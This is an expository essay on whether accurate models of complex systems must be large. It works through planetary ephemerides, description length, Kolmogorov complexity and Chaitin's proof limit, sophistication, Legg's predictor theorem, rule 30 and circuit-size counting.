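# Does an accurate model of a complex system have to be large, whatever concepts it is written in?

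## The question and the ideas it rests on

People predict what a system will do by building a model of it, such as a table, a set of equations or a computer program. Some models are very short for how much they predict. For other systems, every attempt so far has produced a long model, and it is not obvious whether the length comes from the systems or from the concepts people have used to describe them.

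Planetary motion is the classic example of a system that turned out to have a short model. For centuries astronomers predicted the planets' positions with long tables and with circles moving on circles. Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in the early 1600s, and Isaac Newton later showed that the ellipses follow, very nearly, from a single law of gravitation. The motion was the same, but it was now described with orbits instead of positions on the sky, and then with masses and forces.

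Figures in Standish and Williams's *Orbital Ephemerides of the Sun, Moon, and Planets* show how much space this saves. Their approximate formulae use twelve numbers per planet: six for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and six for the rates at which those values change. For Mars, these numbers give the longitude to about 40 arcseconds at any date from 1800 to 2050. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree; the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide.) They take up roughly a hundred decimal digits, or a little over 300 bits, plus some formulae that all the planets share. A daily table of Mars's longitude over the same 250 years, at the same precision, would have more than 90,000 entries and take over a million bits. A table with wider gaps and a rule for filling them would be shorter, but it would also be closer to a theory.

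An ordinary adult knows that milk sours and honey keeps, that a wet dog shakes itself, that people lower their voices in a library but not in a fish market, and many other things about the world. Nobody has found a handful of laws from which all these facts follow, and each fact seems to need to be stated separately. This is weak evidence that no such laws exist, since nobody had found the laws of planetary motion in 1590 either.

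### What the claim says

The claim at issue is that for some systems the long description is unavoidable. To state it exactly, fix a system $S$, a range of questions $Q$ about it, and a precision $\varepsilon$, meaning how much error the answers may contain. Write $L_O(S, Q, \varepsilon)$ for the length in bits of the shortest model that answers those questions to that precision using the concepts of $O$. The claim is then that there is some large number $B$ with

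$$L_O(S, Q, \varepsilon) \ge B \quad \text{for every } O.$$

Anyone who makes the claim has to say roughly what $B$ is. A floor of 300 bits would be unsurprising and would hold for a great many systems, but a floor of a billion bits would mean that nobody could ever fit an accurate model on a page, whatever new concepts they invented.

A model here is any description that lets one predict or reproduce the system's behaviour to the stated precision. It need not be elegant or explain anything, so the daily table of Mars's positions counts as a model.

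The letter $O$ stands for an ontology, the basic concepts or language that a model uses. A model could be written in terms of particles, organisms, program code or network weights. One can record a game of chess as a list of moves or as a film of two people moving pieces of wood, and the list is many thousands of times smaller.

If a model can use any concepts at all, it can be made to look small by inventing words. Somebody could invent a language with a single word that means "everything an adult knows", and the model in that language would be one word long. To prevent this, a model's size must include the definition of every concept that a common starting language lacks. (Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, is the exact form of this idea.) Kepler's ellipse adds little to a model's size, because its definition takes only a line or two and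 applies to every planet's orbit.

### Measuring a model

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. People often use the number of parameters as a stand-in. A parameter is one adjustable number in a model. The straight line $y = ax + b$ has two, $a$ and $b$, and a large neural network has billions, called weights. But two models with the same number of parameters can have different description lengths, because a parameter may need thirty bits or only one, and many parameters together may follow a pattern that takes few bits to state. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a paper on how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that the number of bits used to store a network's weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them, especially when a large network has trained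 on little data.

There is a further complication. Most data are partly regular and partly accidental, and a fair measure of the model should cover only the regular portion. The usual tool for this is a two-part code, which describes data by stating a model and then the detail that the model fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues give the standard formula for the length of the best such code for data $x$:

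$$L(x) = \min_H \left[\, L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H) \,\right]$$

Here $H$ ranges over candidate models and $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model. The second term is the number of bits needed to state the data given the model, and it shrinks as the model assigns the data a higher probability $P$.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads in 900 of 1,000 tosses. With the model "fair coin", the first term is tiny and the second is 1,000 bits. With the model "independent tosses, 90% heads", the first term grows by perhaps ten bits while the second falls to about 469. Writing all 1,000 results into the model would reduce the second term to zero but increase the first by more than the 469 bits saved. The total is therefore smallest with the 90% model, which describes the regularity in the tosses but not their random variation.

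The bits that describe the winning model are the structural part of the code, and the bits that encode the leftovers are the random part. In the claim, a model's size means the size of the structural part. For the coin, that is a dozen or so bits, and it barely grows with more tosses, because a longer run only justifies a slightly more exact percentage. The split depends somewhat on the scheme chosen for writing models down. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls two-part codes "crude" when their designers picked that scheme ad hoc.

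Evidence about size comes as upper bounds and lower bounds. An upper bound shows that a model of a given size is enough, and it is established by producing such a model. For example, *How to compute planetary positions*, an online guide, gives formulae for the positions of the Sun, the Moon and the planets that are accurate to one or two arcminutes. They first ran in 1979 on a pocket calculator, in under two kilobytes of memory. So about 16,000 bits are enough to compute the positions that accurately, not counting the sine and cosine functions already built into the calculator.

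A lower bound on a model's size shows that no smaller model is accurate enough. The easiest lower bounds to prove come from counting. For example, a note that tells a colleague which of 1,000 combinations opens a safe needs ten binary digits, because nine can distinguish only 512 cases. For most systems of interest, no argument this simple is available. Proving a lower bound requires ruling out every smaller model, including those written in concepts nobody has thought of, so a long, failed search for one is not enough. Similarly, a neural network with a trillion weights that predicts text well provides only an upper bound, because it does not rule out a smaller model that predicts equally well.

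### Why precision and range come first

The claim that an accurate model of a complex system must be large is neither true nor false until we state the precision required and the range of questions the model must answer. For example, Standish and Williams describe two levels of model for the motion of the planets in our solar system. One is a set of twelve-number formulae, and the other is DE405, an ephemeris (a computed record of positions over time) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that *The Astronomical Almanac* adopted in 2003.

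| Model | Period | Error for Mars | Error for Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve numbers per planet | 1800 to 2050 | 40 arcseconds | 400 arcseconds |
| Twelve numbers per planet, plus four for Jupiter | 3000 BC to AD 3000 | 100 arcseconds | 600 arcseconds |
| DE405 | Around the early 2000s | Under 0.001 arcseconds, for angles between inner bodies | A few hundredths of an arcsecond |

The figures in the upper two rows are for longitude as seen from the Sun. Accuracy is lower over the longer period, even though Jupiter gets extra terms. DE405, in the bottom row, takes much more description. It needs corrections for general relativity, the flattening of the Earth and the Moon, the tides, the Moon's flexing with a time lag of about four hours, and the pull of 300 asteroids, each with its own orbit and estimated mass. Its accuracy is still limited because astronomers do not know the asteroid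 masses well, and that uncertainty alone makes the inner planets drift from prediction by roughly 0.02 arcseconds a century.

Later ephemerides have the same kind of limits. *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) presented two successors from the same laboratory. According to AAS Nova's *Selections from 2021* (2021), DE440 is best suited to the years 1550 to 2650, and DE441 to the years −13,200 to 17,191.

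The solar system has a short model if predictions only need to be accurate to 40 arcseconds. Accuracy to a thousandth of an arcsecond takes a considerably longer one. If the model must also give the position of every stone on the surface of Mars, it can't be short, even with a law of gravitation. Narrower questions, in turn, can allow a short model of a system thought to need a large one. For example, 26 numbers are enough to predict how often each letter will turn up in a page of English.

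Whether an accurate model has to be large depends on how much accuracy is required. Almost any physical object needs an enormous model if the model must be perfectly accurate about everything, and none does if errors of any size are allowed. The claim that accurate models must be large is worth arguing about only at levels of accuracy in between, such as the level at which an existing large model predicts its subject.

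### Four claims that sound alike

People who call a system complex may mean that its model is large, that its data are noisy, that its behaviour takes a long computation to work out, or that no human can understand the model. These properties often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them, but any of them can hold without the others.

Noise is the easiest to separate out, since the two-part code does it by construction. Finzi and colleagues give the example of an animal photograph with its pixels shuffled at random. The shuffled picture is hard to compress but contains almost nothing to learn, so its bits belong to the random part. Configuration files full of randomly generated keys are similar. The word pairs in a French-English dictionary are about as arbitrary as the keys (nothing about a dog predicts *chien*), but every new text uses them again, so a model of translation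 has to include them. Arbitrary detail that keeps recurring therefore counts as structure, and a system with enough of it would have a large model that contained no deep principle.

The length of a model is separate from the amount of computing needed to run it. A program of a few lines can print the digits of pi indefinitely, so the trillionth digit has a very short description even though it takes a long time to calculate. Planetary motion is a milder example. According to Standish and Williams, the only known way to match the accuracy of modern observations is to integrate the equations of motion numerically, step by step. Taking more steps doesn't make the equations longer. Some processes may allow no shortcut at all, a property called computational irreducibility. Slow prediction from short laws is therefore not evidence that a system's shortest description is long, unless there is also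 a limit on how much computing the model may do.

A model's size does not determine how easily people can understand it. An old telephone directory takes millions of bits but is easy to understand, while a small model can be hard to interpret. John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) uses the example of a small causal diagram in which season affects rain and sprinkler use, and both of these wet the pavement. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged and barely affects the diagram's size, but a reader can no longer tell what the diagram is about.

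### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early and unusually clear statement of the idea in a September 1948 talk, published as *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that a finite network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. Either the description or the network can therefore specify the behaviour, but the theorem does not establish which is shorter.

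Von Neumann thought that simple behaviour is usually easier to describe in words than by laying out the mechanism that produces it. He doubted that this holds for more complex behaviour, and his first example was recognising triangles. We can easily describe how an organism might recognise any two straight-sided triangles as the same kind of thing. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the sides, or with only a shaded interior and no outline, and each addition makes the description longer. Triangles are a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the general ability to see that two shapes are alike, and he saw no basis for guessing whether a full account of it would fill thousands of volumes or millions. The shortest description of visual analogy might be the wiring of the visual brain. He thought it not at all certain that here "a real object might not constitute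 the simplest description of itself".

Von Neumann offered this as a conjecture. In support, he said only that "some results in modern logic" pointed the same way, without naming them. An editor of his papers later asked Kurt Gödel which results he could have meant, and Gödel could only guess. He suggested the theorem that no language can define truth for its own sentences. Because of that theorem, a full description of a mechanism may need terms that are more abstract than the mechanism itself, but Gödel pointed out that this implies nothing about the number of symbols.

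Von Neumann's conjecture also differs from the claim above. He compared words and formal logic only with a wiring diagram, so some other language might give a more compact description than any of these. He also didn't specify how precise the model had to be. He even suspected that a catalogue of triangles would be unavoidably vague about borderline shapes, as one would expect when nobody has said which of those shapes the model must get right.

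People took up the question again in the 2020s, after neural networks with billions of parameters handled language in ways that decades of hand-written rules had not. In online debates from 2022 to 2025, some blamed the training method for making these networks so large and hard to understand, and hoped for smaller, clearer models. Others replied that any model that predicted human writing equally well would be just as unwieldy, because the complexity comes from the world people write about.

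## What can be proved about shortest descriptions

A long description is unavoidable only if no ontology allows a short one, and that includes ontologies nobody has invented yet. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, makes this condition exact. Its central quantity is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits $x$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops:

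$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a general-purpose programming language and $|p|$ is the length in bits of a program $p$ in that language. The definition does not limit the program's running time or memory.

Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) begins with a string of 10,000 ones. A short loop prints it. Only the loop's count grows with the string, and writing 10,000 takes about 14 bits. For a string of fair coin tosses, the shortest program is almost always about as long as the string itself.

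To apply this to models, write the correct answers to the questions in $Q$ one after another as a string $x$. A model that makes no errors has to produce $x$, so it takes at least $K(x)$ bits. A model that may make errors has to produce some string $y$ that is close enough to $x$. If $d(x,y)$ measures the error, the smallest possible model has size

$$L(S, Q, \varepsilon) = \min\{\,K(y) : d(x,y) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

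### Changing the language

The definition of $K$ mentions a particular language, so a different language could give a different answer. The difference has a limit, however. Take the shortest Java program that prints $x$, and put in front of it a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java into LISP. The result is a LISP program that prints $x$. The shortest LISP program is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the compiler. A compiler in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. For any two general-purpose languages,

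$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

where $C$ is the length of the longer translator and does not depend on $x$. This is the invariance theorem. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the construction to a self-extracting archive. If you don't know whether a friend has the right decompression program, you send the program along with the compressed file.

An ontology $O$ fits this scheme as long as there is a procedure for turning models in $O$ into predictions. Let $v_O$ be that procedure, written out in the common language $U$. Then

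$$K_O(x) + |v_O| \ge K_U(x)$$

The model and the definitions of its concepts together take at least $K_U(x)$ bits, whatever the concepts are. This is what "in any ontology" means here. The bound holds even for concepts nobody has thought of, because the proof assumes only that a person or machine could follow the rules for using them.

The term $|v_O|$ accounts for a language that has a single word for everything an adult knows, because the bits missing from the model are in the translator. The choice of common language $U$ also matters, since somebody could choose one with the model already built in. A sensible choice is a language whose designers settled on it before anyone used it to describe the system.

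Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the theory is "inherently asymptotic". It supports statements about how complexity grows as strings get longer, but saying that one string has complexity 300 means little, because a change of language could shift the figure by more than 300. The shift matters less when the floor is larger. If a translator between two ordinary languages takes a million bits, switching languages changes a billion-bit floor by at most 0.1%.

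Recoding the data makes little difference either. Shen proves that applying a fixed computable procedure to a string raises its complexity by at most a constant. Converting planetary positions between Earth-centred and Sun-centred coordinates therefore leaves their complexity almost unchanged. A list of chess moves is shorter than a film of the game because it leaves out the players' hands and the light in the room, so it cannot answer questions about them. When a new ontology shortens a model that can still answer all the same questions, a short description was also possible in the old language, though it would have to include definitions of the new concepts.

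### Counting short descriptions

There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than $2^{n-c}$ strings can have programs shorter than $n-c$ bits. Since there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, fewer than one in $2^c$ of them has a description more than $c$ bits shorter than itself. With $c = 20$, that is fewer than one in a million. Shen gives the hypothetical example of a company that claims its program compresses every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size or less. The claim must be false, because there are too few short files for each long file to have its own compressed version.

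This is a true lower bound, and it needs no assumption about what programmers might find. But it applies to strings as a group and does not identify any particular string as complex. Most of the strings it covers are also patternless, so their descriptions are long because they record noise, and we can't infer from them whether a system needs a large model.

### Chaitin's limit on proofs

To show that a particular string is complex, we would have to rule out every shorter program for it. The obstacle resembles Berry's paradox. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a version with the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has nineteen syllables, so it describes a number that supposedly has no description that short. Programming languages have an exact rule for what counts as a description, which English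 lacks, so the same reasoning applied to programs gives a proof instead of a paradox.

Suppose some program could compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with complexity above a sufficiently large number. That program would be far shorter than the complexity of the string it printed, which is a contradiction, so no program computes $K$. One can still approach $K(x)$ from above by running all the shorter programs in parallel and noting each one that prints $x$. The best length found so far will eventually reach $K(x)$, but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print $x$.

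Chaitin applied the same argument to proofs. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine can list all the theorems. Suppose all the theorems of a system are true, and a program searches its proofs until it finds one for a statement of the form "$K(x) > n$", then prints that $x$. If the axioms, rules and search code take $f$ bits, the program takes about $f + \log_2 n$ bits. When $f$ is 8,000 and $n$ is a million, that is about 8,020 bits. If the search succeeded, this program would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. Every such system therefore has a constant $L$ such that it cannot prove "$K(x) > n$" for any string $x$ when $n$ is above $L$, although such statements are true of almost all long strings.

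Shen roughly estimates that $L$ is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and language. Finzi and colleagues say it is often no more than a few thousand, far below the terabytes of information that they attribute to frontier AI models. Chaitin took the theorem to show that a theory cannot prove a string to be more complex than the theory itself. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), the logician Panu Raatikainen objected that $L$ depends heavily on the choice of universal language, so it is a doubtful measure of how much information the axioms contain. This objection does not affect the limit itself.

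Shen points out the strange consequence that if you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the complexity of the string is almost certainly above 100,000, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) includes a proof that an algorithm can compute a suitable constant from a given theory, but that no algorithm can produce, for each theory, a string whose complexity exceeds that constant.

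This means that for any particular system, such as a language or a living cell, proofs about Kolmogorov complexity can establish large upper bounds but not large lower ones. Anyone with enough computing time can check an upper bound by running the program that gives it, but nobody can prove that every adequate program has more than a billion bits. Allowing errors does not remove this limit, because a perfectly accurate model is also accurate to within $\varepsilon$. A proof that all models within $\varepsilon$ are large would therefore also prove that $K(x)$ is large.

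Some weaker lower bounds can still be proved. If we know that a random process produced some data, the counting argument gives a lower bound that holds with high probability. But nobody has a comparable account of how a language or a cell came to be the way it is. Lower bounds are also provable in principle if we cap running time, because we could run every shorter program up to the cap and check that none works. But there are about $10^{90}$ programs of 300 bits, so running them all would be infeasible even for a model as small as the formulae for Mars.

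### A coin and a telephone directory

Complexity includes noise, so it can be far larger than the model. Suppose the bent coin gives 900,000 heads in a million tosses. The record then has a complexity of about 469,000 bits, because each toss contributes

$$H(0.9) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The model is still only about ten bits long, apart from a short fixed program for independent tosses. Ten bits are enough to specify the bias to about one part in a thousand, and the rounding lengthens the record of the tosses by at most about two bits. Specifying the exact number of heads instead would take 20 bits and shorten the rest of the description by about ten, so the total would hardly change. Predicting the next toss requires only the ten bits, since the other 469,000 record past tosses.

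A hundred million tosses would justify using about 13 bits to state the coin's bias. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) notes that a system that depends on the exact value of a real number has infinite complexity by most such measures. This is because the number of bits required keeps growing with the logarithm of the amount of data, though it is tiny for any finite record.

If a telephone company assigns seven-digit numbers to 100,000 subscribers by lottery, each number takes about 23 bits and the whole directory takes about 2.3 million, leaving aside the names. The digits are random, and a program that answers every lookup correctly has to reproduce all of them. By the counting argument, fewer than one such directory in $2^{300{,}000}$ has a correct lookup program of two million bits, so an accurate model is almost certainly about as large as the directory.

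The old record of the coin does not help with new tosses, but every lookup in the directory returns to the same arbitrary entries.

### Sophistication

The standard way to separate structure from noise in an individual string is a quantity called sophistication, which Koppel introduced in 1988. In this theory, a model for a string $x$ is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes $x$. One describes $x$ by giving a program that lists $S$ and then the position of $x$ in the list, which takes $\log_2 |S|$ bits. A good model makes this two-part description nearly as short as the shortest description of any kind:

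$$K(S) + \log_2 |S| \le K(x) + c$$

where $c$ is a small allowance. The sophistication of $x$ is the smallest $K(S)$ among the sets that pass this test. For the coin, a suitable $S$ is the set of all records of a million tosses with 900,000 heads.

Taking the smallest $K(S)$ matters because the set that contains only $x$ always passes too. That set puts all the noise into the model, as Grünwald and Vitányi point out. With the smallest $K(S)$, a patternless string has almost no sophistication. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) says that the description of such a string's structure "is empty".

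According to *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020), models in the form of sets, probability distributions or computable functions give essentially the same results. The choice of the allowance $c$ matters more. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports that for some strings a slight increase in $c$ lowers the sophistication by three quarters of the string's length, so a single figure for "the amount of structure" in such a string is not very meaningful.

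Chaitin's limit also applies to sophistication. High sophistication implies high complexity, so, as Finzi and colleagues point out, nobody can prove that a particular string has a sophistication above the same constant $L$. A diagonal argument shows that highly sophisticated strings exist. *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, calls strings of a closely related kind "exotic" and shows that they have a small probability under every computable probability distribution. (A distribution that puts all its weight on one exotic string is an exception, but its own description has to contain that string.) The structure in such strings is also unlike what scientists usually look for. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) shows that the smallest adequate model of a string holds information about which computer programs eventually stop.

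These results seem to be strong evidence against the claim that some systems need large models. If short laws plus chance produced everything around us, then a short program containing those laws and the probabilities is a near-optimal model of a typical outcome. With unlimited computing, almost everything, including languages and cells, would then have low sophistication.

Low sophistication does not guarantee a small model in the sense of $L(S, Q, \varepsilon)$, where the answers have to come from the model alone. The directory has low sophistication, because "all directories that assign a seven-digit number to each of these names" is a short description of a set in which the real directory is typical. The 2.3 million bits of actual numbers go into the random part. They stay there even if the data are a long log of lookups in which every number turns up many times, because a short model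 can specify that the log follows some fixed table and leave the table itself to the random part. But someone who has to answer the next lookup without the log needs the whole table. The same holds for the word pairs in a French-English dictionary.

### How size falls as the allowed error grows

Kolmogorov proposed looking at the whole trade-off between a model's size and what it leaves out. His structure function gives, for each limit $\alpha$ on the size of the model, the smallest number of bits that still have to go into the random part:

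$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S \{\, \log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha \,\}$$

He presented the idea in talks in 1974 and left only a short abstract in writing, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, reproduce and explain. For the million tosses, leaving out the fixed cost of the program and of stating the number of tosses, the function looks like this:

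| Bits in the model | What the model states | Bits left over |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Nothing about the coin | 1,000,000 |
| About 10 | Heads come up 90% of the time | 469,000 |
| About 100,000 | The bias and part of the record | 369,000 |
| About 469,000 | The complete record | 0 |

The model's first ten bits remove more than half a million bits from the remainder. Each bit after that removes only one, so those bits only encode noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi identify the bend in the curve as the point where the model holds all the structure in the data, with smaller models underfitting and larger ones overfitting.

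They also prove that the curve can have almost any shape. Each extra bit of model has to remove at least one bit of remainder, but any curve that meets this and similar obvious constraints belongs to some string, to within a small logarithmic margin. Some strings have curves that bend after ten bits of model, while others have curves that don't bend until the model contains the entire string. We therefore can't determine by mathematics alone whether the data from a given system have a small model.

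A rate-distortion curve is closely related to the structure function. It plots $L(S, Q, \varepsilon)$, the size of the smallest description that keeps the error within $\varepsilon$, against $\varepsilon$. For the directory, exact answers take 2.3 million bits. If the last two digits of each number may be wrong, 1.7 million are enough, and if only the first three digits have to be right, a million are. The size falls in proportion to the number of digits given up, so no small model gets most of the digits right. For planetary motion, by contrast, the first 300 bits or so already bring the error for Mars down to 40 arcseconds.

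The curve also depends on what counts as an error. Grünwald and Vitányi use a picture of rain as an example. If the channel has little capacity, the sender can transmit only that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The new picture would be badly wrong pixel by pixel, but it would do as well as the original for someone who only wants a picture of rain. Similarly, a model that writes plausible English is judged by a different error measure from one that predicts the next word of a particular book, and the two may need to be very different sizes.

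Nobody can compute these curves exactly, because they depend on $K$. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, estimated them by using ordinary compression programs in place of $K$. They reported good results for lossy compression and noise removal, although the search was slow. Such estimates are upper bounds, for the same reason as before.

### Legg's theorem

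The arguments so far concern a model of one system. A predictor that has to work for many different systems must be large, as Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered programs that read the beginning of an infinite sequence of bits and guess the next bit. Such a program learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. Legg allowed the predictor unlimited computing time and data.

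The proof takes any predictor $p$ and builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what $p$ predicts from the bits before it. For example, if $p$ predicts 0 at the start and afterwards always predicts a repeat of the last bit, the sequence is 101010 and so on. The predictor is wrong at every step, so it never learns the sequence.

The sequence is also hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program for it needs only a copy of $p$ and a fixed number of extra bits, $c$, for the instruction to reverse each guess. Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. The sequence that contradicts $p$ cannot be one of them, so its complexity is above $n$. Since that complexity is at most $K(p) + c$, it follows that

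$$K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that can learn to predict every sequence with up to a billion bits of complexity must itself have close to a billion bits of complexity. This also holds for predictors that give probabilities, because the sequence can always continue with the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability.

Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact. A predictor of about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the data so far. Nearly all of its bits encode the number of those programs that go on producing output forever. The predictor is therefore large, but it doesn't store facts about language, cells or anything else in the world.

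The theorem concerns only the length of a predictor, and only the worst case over all sequences, so it does not show that a powerful predictor must be hard to read, as some readers have argued. For a single sequence, the predictor can be much smaller than the sequence's own complexity. A sequence that repeats the same block of a million random bits forever has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a short program that looks for repetition will learn to predict it. As with the log of lookups, the program can be small because the arbitrary part comes from the data, so it cannot predict the block the first time it appears.

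Legg proved that for every size, some individual sequences need a predictor at least that large, and that these sequences are extremely hard to generate. A single predictor of fixed size learns every sequence for which some program produces the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all sufficiently large $n$. For $n = 300$ that limit is about $10^{90}$ steps. If this predictor fails to learn a sequence, every program that generates the sequence must exceed the limit for infinitely many $n$. Legg shows that the limit could be raised to $2^{2^n}$ or higher without changing the result. Such sequences may not occur in nature. If a computer can simulate a process at any reasonable speed, the small predictor will eventually learn its output.

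That predictor shows that Legg's theorem does not prove that predicting the real world takes a large program, but the predictor is useless in practice. After 100 bits it would have to run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, and it could make a very large number of errors before its predictions became consistently correct.

Reversing a guess takes almost no computation, so the sequence that contradicts a fast predictor takes only slightly longer to generate than the predictor's guesses. Legg notes that a version of the theorem therefore holds for measures of complexity that also count running time. Such sequences are feasible to produce, although the closest thing to one in ordinary life is probably an opponent who can work out your every move in advance. Legg suggested that a more useful theory might have to limit the computing power of both the process and the predictor, and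 also consider how quickly the predictor learns. Epiplexity, a later measure, is the size of the best model for an observer with a fixed limit on computation.

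## Simple laws that still call for large predictors

The known laws of physics fit on a few pages, and a program that applied them step by step would be fairly short. If everything in the world follows from those laws, the world seems to have a short description, and so do the languages and living cells in it.

One difficulty with this argument is that the laws alone do not determine what happens. A simulation also needs a starting state and, in quantum physics, the outcomes of chance events. Arbitrary facts, such as the word pairs in a French-English dictionary, depend on that starting state and those outcomes as well as on the laws.

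The other difficulty is computing time. A glass of water contains about $10^{25}$ molecules. A simulation that updated each of them once every femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds) would need $10^{40}$ updates to simulate one second. At $10^{18}$ updates a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, this would take about 300 trillion years. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so the simulation still counts as a good short model. Practical prediction requires a faster model, if one exists, and that model may or may not have to be longer.

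Cellular automata are convenient for studying this because their laws can be written in only a few bits, they involve no chance, and the experimenter knows the starting state exactly.

### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change colour in steps, each according to the colours around it. In the 256 elementary automata, the cells lie in a row, they are black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colourings, so a list of eight answers specifies a rule completely. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered the rules by reading that list as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

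| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour of the centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From a single black cell, the rule produces the rows 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and so on. Much of the pattern that follows looks random.

Physicists usually look for shortcuts, such as a formula that gives a planet's position next year without tracing its path day by day. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) argued that many systems have no such shortcut. Any shortcut has to run on a computer, and some physical systems can carry out every computation a computer can. A computer cannot in general compute its own future faster than by running, so a system that can act as a computer has no general shortcut either. Wolfram called this lack of a shortcut computational irreducibility.

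Wolfram compared the work of answering a question with the length of the question. Asking for the colour of a cell after $t$ steps requires writing down $t$, which takes about $\log_2 t$ binary digits. If the automaton repeats every two steps, the last digit is enough to determine the colour. If the automaton can act as a universal computer, the general method takes about $t$ steps. When $t$ is a million, that means about a million steps to answer a question 20 binary digits long.

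This argument covers only automata that can act as universal computers. Wolfram expected most automata with random-looking patterns, such as rule 30, to be irreducible too, but he did not prove it. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) wrote that rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew to be provably irreducible. Rule 30's irreducibility was still a conjecture.

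Even if the conjecture is true, rule 30 takes only eight bits to write down. Its first million rows contain $10^{12}$ cells, and a short program can print all of them from those eight bits and the 20 bits of the row count. The program can be short even though the computation is long, as with programs that compute the digits of pi.

A limit on computing time favors a longer predictor only if the extra length makes prediction faster. If no method is faster than simulation, a predictor without enough time to run the simulation can only guess, and a program that guesses is short.

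A precomputed table always saves a little time. It lists what happens to a block of $N$ cells over $N$ steps, for every colouring of that block and the two blocks beside it, so it has $2^{3N}$ entries. With $N = 1$ it is the rule itself, with eight entries. With $N = 10$ it has about a billion entries, and each lookup moves ten cells forward by ten steps. Every further step per lookup makes the table eight times larger, so saving time this way takes a lot of memory.

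### Counting circuits

Some functions can be computed quickly only by something large. The standard proof uses logic circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. A circuit has no loops, so each gate works once per input, and the number of gates measures both the circuit's size and the work it does.

The mathematician Claude Shannon took up the design of such circuits in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). He noted that working out what a given circuit does is comparatively simple, while finding the best circuit for a given task is harder. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, give his counting result in modern form. Most functions that turn $n$ input bits into one output bit need about

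$$\frac{2^n}{n}$$

gates. For $n = 20$, that is about 52,000.

In a rough version of the count, a function of 20 bits gives a one-bit answer for each of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, inputs, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ such functions. Each gate in a circuit of 30,000 gates can be described in 34 bits, four for its type and 15 for the source of each of its two inputs, so the whole circuit takes at most 1,020,000 bits. There are so few descriptions of that length that fewer than one function in $2^{28{,}000}$ has a circuit that small. A more careful count raises the figure to $2^n/n$ gates for functions of $n$ bits. Beame and Sabharwal also state Oleg Lupanov's 1965 result that every function has a circuit of about this size, so a typical function needs nearly as many gates as the hardest one.

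Shannon's count, like the earlier count of short programs, applies to functions as a group. It does not identify a hard one, so we cannot use it to show that a function people care about, such as recognising a face, needs a large circuit. *Our Adversary*, a textbook chapter on circuits, calls proving lower bounds on circuit size for a given function the central problem of the field. This is difficult because small circuits can work in very counterintuitive ways, and a proof has to exclude them all.

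The typical function in Shannon's count is also patternless, so it has no short program either. But some functions have a short program and no small circuit. One example is the first function, in a fixed list of all functions of 20 bits, that no circuit of 30,000 gates computes. A short program could find it by searching through some $2^{1{,}020{,}000}$ circuits. So a function with a short description can still require a large predictor if the predictor has to be fast, at least when somebody constructed the function for that purpose.

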